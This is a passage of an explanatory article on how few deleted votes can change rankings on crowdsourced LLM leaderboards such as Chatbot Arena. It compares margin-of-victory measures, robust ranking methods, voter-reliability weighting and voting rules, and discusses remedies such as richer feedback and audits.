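Huang and colleagues encourage people to run their check on a leaderboard before publishing results. A platform could then print "first place, changed by at most 2 deletions" next to a model's name. "At most" is necessary because AMIP can miss smaller sets of decisive votes. On Webdev Arena, where the two searches needed 179 and 18 deletions, publishing the larger number could have made the lead look about ten times as secure as it was. The platform should report the smallest number anyone has found and release the votes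 so that others can look for a smaller one.

A second count would show whether deleting a few votes can only reverse a near tie or can also make the wrong model look clearly better. To measure this, Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted votes until the lower-ranked model's confidence interval lay entirely above that of the model it overtook.

| Dataset | Ranks compared | Deletions to reverse the order | Deletions to give the lower model a clear lead |
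|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (people) | 22 and 23 | 2 | 19 |
| MT-bench (people) | 2 and 3 | 13 | 62 |
| Vision Arena | 14 and 15 | 4 | 43 |
| Webdev Arena | 12 and 13 | 3 | 342 |

Deleting three votes reverses the order of the Webdev Arena pair, but giving the lower-ranked model a clear lead requires deleting more than 300. On Chatbot Arena, deleting 19 votes is enough to produce a ranking that would mislead even a reader who checks the intervals.

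Oyarhoseini and colleagues also score each dataset for the stability of first place, of the confidence intervals and of the whole order. Their overall score matches the average of these three scores, which hides the most important difference. Chatbot Arena gets 0.656 overall and MT-bench gets 0.662, although changing first place took 5 deletions on Chatbot Arena and 92 on MT-bench. Their first-place scores are 0.001 and 0.048, but their other scores are all above 0.95. The number of deletions needed to change first place is more useful to a buyer than the overall score.

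Some leaderboards already publish other checks. *DashArena* (2026) ranks eight language models on building interactive data dashboards, using 3,325 verdicts from a judge model. Replacing Bradley–Terry with a similar formula, or with average win rates, left the order unchanged. Removing one topic at a time moved no model by more than two places. These checks don't measure how many well-chosen verdicts would change the order, which would require a worst-case search.

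### The margin of victory

Researchers who study elections use a similar measure, called the margin of victory. Xia (2012), in *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules*, defines it as the smallest number of voters who could change the winner by voting differently. If A gets 60 votes and B gets 40, the margin is 10, because ten switches produce a tie and Xia counts a tie as a change in the set of winners. Reaching the same tie by deleting A's votes would take 20 deletions, so the margin is closer to a count of reversed votes than to a count of deleted ones.

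When the candidate with the most votes wins, the margin is half the lead, rounded up. The margin is much harder to compute under some other rules, such as instant-runoff voting, in which voters rank the candidates and the weakest candidate drops out in each round. Xia proves that even deciding whether the margin is 1 is NP-complete under this rule, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. For several other rules, including Borda count, which gives points for each position on a ballot, he found fast exact methods. A platform could prefer such a rule because it could publish an exact margin instead of an upper limit. However, Xia's results are for ballots that rank all the candidates, not for votes on two answers.

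*Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2019) defines a margin for every competitor. A winner's margin is the smallest total weight of results that must be reversed to stop it from winning. Any other competitor's margin is the negative of the smallest total weight that must be reversed to make it a winner.

Suppose voters compare four models, A, B, C and D, in pairs, with 100 votes for each pair. A beats B by 52 to 48. A and B each beat C and D by 60 to 40, and C beats D by the same margin. Copeland's rule ranks models by the number of opponents they beat. It takes 3 changed votes to reverse the majority between A and B, and 11 to reverse any other majority.

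| Model | Opponents beaten | Margin in votes | Cheapest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +3 | B beats A |
| B | 2 | −3 | B beats A |
| C | 1 | −11 | C beats A, so A, B and C share first place |
| D | 0 | −22 | D beats A and B, so A and D share first place |

The margins show that B is much closer to first place than C is, but the ranks do not. The smallest change that puts a model in first place may involve only votes between other models. Brill and colleagues give an example, under a different rule, in which reversing one result between two competitors makes a third competitor a winner.

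### Limiting the effect of upsets

In the Bradley–Terry fit, a vote's effect depends on the difference between the actual and predicted result. A platform could cap this difference at 0.5, so that an upset counts no more than a loss to an equally rated opponent.

The benefit is small. In the earlier example, two deletions close a gap of 0.3 points, and the cap would raise that number to four at best.

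The cap also distorts the scores. Suppose a model wins 90 of 100 votes against one opponent. If the cap limits the influence of each loss to 0.5, the fit predicts a 94.4% chance of winning instead of 90%, because the wins and losses balance when 90 × 0.056 is about 10 × 0.5. A platform would have to correct for this or accept exaggerated gaps between strong and weak models. Oyarhoseini and colleagues leave outlier-robust versions of the Bradley–Terry fit to future work, so their deletion counts don't show whether one would help.

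### Corrupted comparisons

Other methods assume that some of the data are false. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) considers malicious voters who can work together and who know the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm. It shows that Rank Centrality, a popular alternative method for fitting Bradley–Terry scores, performs badly even when a small fixed fraction of voters is malicious. In experiments on artificial and real data, the paper's own algorithm still found good rankings. Agarwal and colleagues addressed a similar problem in *Rank aggregation from pairwise comparisons in the presence of adversarial corruptions* (2020).

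*CURATRON* (2024) looks for corrupted entries in the table of win rates between all pairs of models. Bradley–Terry score gaps add up along a chain of comparisons, so each win rate can be predicted from the others. This lets the algorithm separate out entries that contradict the rest of the table.

The paper proves that this recovers an approximately correct ranking with high probability. The proof requires that at most n/1024 entries per model be corrupted, where n is the number of models, and the limit is often lower. With 64 models, the guarantee doesn't allow even one corrupted entry. The algorithm may work better in practice than the proof guarantees, but it looks for pairs whose overall result is wrong, and two odd votes among hundreds barely change a pair's win rate.

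*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, still estimates the scores accurately when a small number of comparisons are arbitrarily wrong. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' results, because deleting two votes may move a score by only 0.3 points and still change the leader if the gap between the top two models is smaller than that. A method that estimates scores accurately could therefore still fail a worst-case test of whether deleting a few votes changes the order.

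### Weighting voters by reliability

A platform can also estimate how reliable each voter is. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, add an ability aₖ for voter k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(i beats j, according to voter k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aₖ(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

When two models' scores differ by 0.405, a voter with an ability of 1 prefers the better model 60% of the time. An ability of 2 raises this to 69%, and a voter with an ability of 0 chooses at random. A voter with a negative ability usually prefers the worse model. The fit estimates all the scores and abilities together, and votes from voters with low abilities have less effect on the scores.

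The formula would fit equally well if every score and every ability changed sign, but this would reverse the ranking. Liu and colleagues prevent this by making the abilities add up to 1, because they assume most voters are careful. Without that rule, five runs from random starting points appear to have produced one order twice and its reverse three times.

They tested the method on a dataset of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from 2023. Because a voter's ability is hard to estimate from a few votes, they kept only people who had voted at least 50 times. That left 42 voters and 4,321 votes, or 13% of the data. The method's mean squared error in predicting votes was slightly lower than that of a fit without abilities (0.1208 compared with 0.1234), but the difference is smaller than the reported variation of about 0.003 in each figure.

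The results were stronger in simulations of bad voters, which reversed or randomized some people's votes or turned them into ties. Turning all the altered votes into ties hardly affected any method. In the other cases, am-ELO's rankings were 30% as inconsistent with the original ranking as those from the ordinary methods. am-ELO also gave nearly all the bad voters negative abilities.

This is good evidence that the method can find people who vote badly many times. The method offers less protection against a few unusual votes from occasional visitors, because the platform can't judge anyone's reliability from two or three votes. Outsiders often can't apply it, because public data may omit voters' identities. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that they are missing from the Arena votes it uses. The simulations also altered all of a chosen person's votes, whereas a worst-case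 search picks the most influential votes, regardless of who cast them.

### Rules from voting theory

Voting theory offers rules that count majorities instead of fitting win rates. A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every other candidate by a majority, and Bradley–Terry doesn't always put it first. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five voters and three candidates. Two voters rank the candidates A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. But A wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and C wins only 6, so Bradley–Terry puts A first.

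Their method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, looks for scores whose order contradicts as few votes as possible. Counting contradictions directly would give a function with sudden jumps, which is hard to minimize. The method therefore gives each vote for model a over model b a smooth penalty:

1 / (1 + exp((θₐ − θᵦ)/τ))

Here τ controls how gradual the change is. The penalty is near 0 if the scores strongly agree with the vote and near 1 if they strongly disagree. In Bradley–Terry, the penalty for an upset keeps growing as the gap between the two scores widens. Lanctot and colleagues prove that if a Condorcet winner exists, the scores with the lowest total penalty put it first. But optimization may fail to find those scores, because the total penalty can have several local minima.

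They tested the method in several ways:

- On 12,680 sets of real rankings, it put an existing Condorcet winner first in at least 92% of cases in every size group up to 500 candidates, but in only 56% of cases with more than 500.
- In simulated tournaments with 20 players, it came closest to the true order when at least 59% of the possible pairs had never met.
- On games of Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, it misordered an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs in each new game, compared with 8.34 for Elo.

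None of these tests searched for the few votes that would change first place. Upsets would probably matter less, because with τ = 1 a vote pulls on the scores with a strength of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 between equal models and only 0.09 when one side has a 90% chance of winning. But this gives the most influence to direct votes between close models, which decide between two nearly equal leaders.

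A majority between two models can also depend on very few votes. The 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes average about 29 for each of the 2,016 possible pairs. If one leading model beats another by 15 to 14, deleting two of the winner's votes reverses the majority. Bradley–Terry can compare the same two models using thousands of their votes against other opponents as well.

In the five-voter example, switching between the two rules changes the winner but doesn't make first place more secure, because reversing one of the 15 comparisons can change the winner under either rule. Reversing one of the three votes for C over A makes A the Condorcet winner. Reversing one of the two votes for A over C puts C first under Bradley–Terry.

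*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) compared several voting rules for combining language models' rankings of one another's answers. The Kemeny–Young rule, which minimizes the total number of pairwise disagreements, agreed with human rankings most closely and most consistently. This agreement is a reason to trust the rule's results more, but it doesn't show how many votes would be needed to change the order.

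Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) come closest to a worst-case comparison of rules in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* They asked how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training to put it first. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks when the leaderboard averaged scores, and 22 when it averaged win rates, the share of other models that a model beats on each task. Averaging win rates makes rigging harder because training on a task can raise a model's score enormously, but its win rate rises only with the number of other models it passes.

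The choice of rule can therefore greatly affect how well a ranking resists this kind of manipulation. But the median describes a typical model on the list, which may start far behind the leader, so we can infer little from it about a close runner-up. The rule that did best also has another weakness. According to Huang and colleagues, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) showed that someone can raise a model's average win rate by adding many slightly weaker models.

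### Every rule has a switching point

Suppose a rule puts A first on one set of votes and B first on another set of the same size. If the first set is changed into the second one vote at a time, the leader must change at some step, and the vote changed at that step decides first place. Any rule that always names a single leader based on the votes therefore has some set of votes in which one vote is decisive, and using a different rule can only change which sets those are.

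A platform could, for example, keep the current leader until a rival is 5 points ahead. Deleting two votes would then no longer change the leader when the gap is 0.3 points, but it could when a rival leads by 4.9 or 5.1 points. The order would depend on which model reached first place earlier. Letting models share first place also creates a cutoff that a few votes can move a model across, as happened when deletions changed Arena's first-ranked group.

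Xia considers large elections in which voters' rankings are independent draws from a single distribution that gives every possible ranking some chance. He proves that, for all the voting rules he studies, the margin of victory typically grows in proportion to either the number of voters or its square root. The Bradley–Terry arithmetic gave the same two growth rates, with the slower one for equally good models. Replacing Bradley–Terry with one of Xia's rules would not avoid this slower growth when the candidates are truly tied.

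A new ranking rule can still be worthwhile if it reduces the effect of careless or dishonest voters, but it is unlikely to stop a few votes from changing the order of two models that people like almost equally.

### When unusual votes are real preferences

Rules that discount surprising votes also discount some real preferences. Suppose that 10% of users prefer a small model to a famous one because they want very short answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, all their votes count as upsets. The cap described above would reduce the small model's predicted share of wins from 10% to 5.6%, even though nobody had voted carelessly.

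Reliability weights have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues prove that if two people judged the same pairs, the one whose votes agree more with the overall ranking receives the higher ability. Someone with consistent but unusual preferences can therefore receive a low ability, and the platform may exclude them if it falls below a threshold. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single number captures only part of a voter's ability. Before excluding anyone, a platform could check whether the person's votes are consistent with one another, to help distinguish unusual taste from random clicking.

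*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that Bradley–Terry already hides differences in voters' preferences. It constructs two groups of voters whose pairwise votes add up to the same totals, so the fit gives both groups the same ranking of six models. However, a user from the first group who tries the top three models is much less likely to find a suitable one than a user from the second. The paper proposes leaderboards that represent different preferences fairly. Such a leaderboard might put a model that a minority loves near the top, whereas a rule that discounts unusual votes would lower its rank.

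### Asking voters how sure they are

Huang and colleagues recommend richer feedback, better prompts and more careful annotation, but they did not test any of these remedies.

The simplest addition would be to ask voters how confident they are. Huang and colleagues note that Arena could easily weight each vote by the answer when it fits the scores. If the people who cast the two decisive votes had said they were unsure, those votes would have moved the scores less.

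But confidence weights can also make a ranking depend on fewer votes. Suppose that half the votes have a weight of 3 and half have a weight of 1. Deleting a vote with a weight of 3 then moves a score 1.5 times as far as deleting a vote of average weight. If the weights didn't change the gap between two models, a gap that took 97 deletions to close without weights would take about 65. People who are confidently wrong would also have more influence. A trial would need to check whether careless voters report low confidence, and then count the deletions again.

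*compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's arena, whose leaderboard combines votes on whole conversations with reactions to individual messages. The paper advises readers to treat the positions as "indicative rather than definitive". This shows that collecting richer feedback is practical, but not that it makes the ranking less sensitive to a few votes.

### Prompts that separate models

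Huang and colleagues suggest filtering out uninformative prompts and sending specialized prompts to people with the relevant knowledge. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) also criticizes preference-based leaderboards for relying too heavily on very easy or highly objective queries.

How much filtering helps depends on how the platform uses the voters' time. Suppose voters compare models A and B 1,000 times. On 500 easy prompts, each model wins 250 votes. On 500 hard prompts, A wins 300 and B wins 200. The next table compares three ways to use the votes.

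| Votes counted | A's wins | B's wins | Deletions that produce a tie | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 550 | 450 | 100 | 10% |
| Only the 500 on hard prompts | 300 | 200 | 100 | 20% |
| 1,000 new votes on hard prompts | 600 | 400 | 200 | 20% |

Throwing away the easy prompts doubles the percentage of votes that must be deleted to change the ranking, but leaves the number unchanged. The number rises only if people spend the saved time voting on hard prompts. A platform that reported only the percentage could claim an improvement just by discarding data.

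Benchmark designers call a related goal separability. Huang and colleagues, citing Li and colleagues (2025), describe it as having wide enough gaps between models that the ranking stays stable on a random subset of the data. DashArena runs this kind of test by repeatedly sampling its tasks, refitting the scores and comparing each new ranking with the full one. Separability is a sensible goal, but random sampling is a weaker test than worst-case deletion.

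Choosing prompts because they separate models well also changes what the ranking measures. Huang and colleagues cite poetry and film recommendations as topics where differences between top models may mean less because tastes vary. A leaderboard without these topics might have wider gaps but be less useful to the people who ask about them. No fair choice of prompts will separate two models that are equally good at everything.

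### Experts and second opinions

The annotators' skill may partly explain why MT-bench was so stable, but Huang and colleagues didn't test its effect separately. A fair comparison would have experts and ordinary visitors judge the same answers, then run the same search on both sets of votes.

Huang and colleagues also suggest that mediators could review crowdsourced votes. Reviewing only the votes that a worst-case search finds would bias the ranking, even though those votes matter most. The search finds votes that keep the leader ahead, so mediators who removed mistakes only from that list would leave similar mistakes that helped the runner-up. They should review comparable votes for both models, without knowing which model each decision would help.

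Election audits offer a better procedure, in which officials compare a random sample of electronic votes with paper records. Xia explains that they need to check fewer votes when the margin of victory is larger. A leaderboard has no paper record of what a voter meant, and as Broderick told MIT News, "We can never know what was in the user's mind". A platform could instead show the same two answers to several other people.

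Suppose it did this for 400 random votes and the reviewers judged 20 to be mistakes. The estimated error rate would be 5%, give or take about 2 percentage points. In a dataset of 57,477 votes, that would be nearly 2,900 mistakes. Many would cancel out, but this check still could not confirm a first place that depends on two votes, though it could confirm a lead that survives thousands of reversals.

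Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that a platform that finds highly influential votes could delay an update or collect more votes on the models concerned. They tested a method for choosing which pairs to show voters next so as to narrow one model's confidence interval. Averaged over all their results, 12 votes added this way narrowed the interval more than 12 chosen by an Arena-style method, but the reduction was below 1% in every dataset. They simulated the added votes by having the higher-scoring model always win, and they did not measure how many votes would have to be deleted to change the order.
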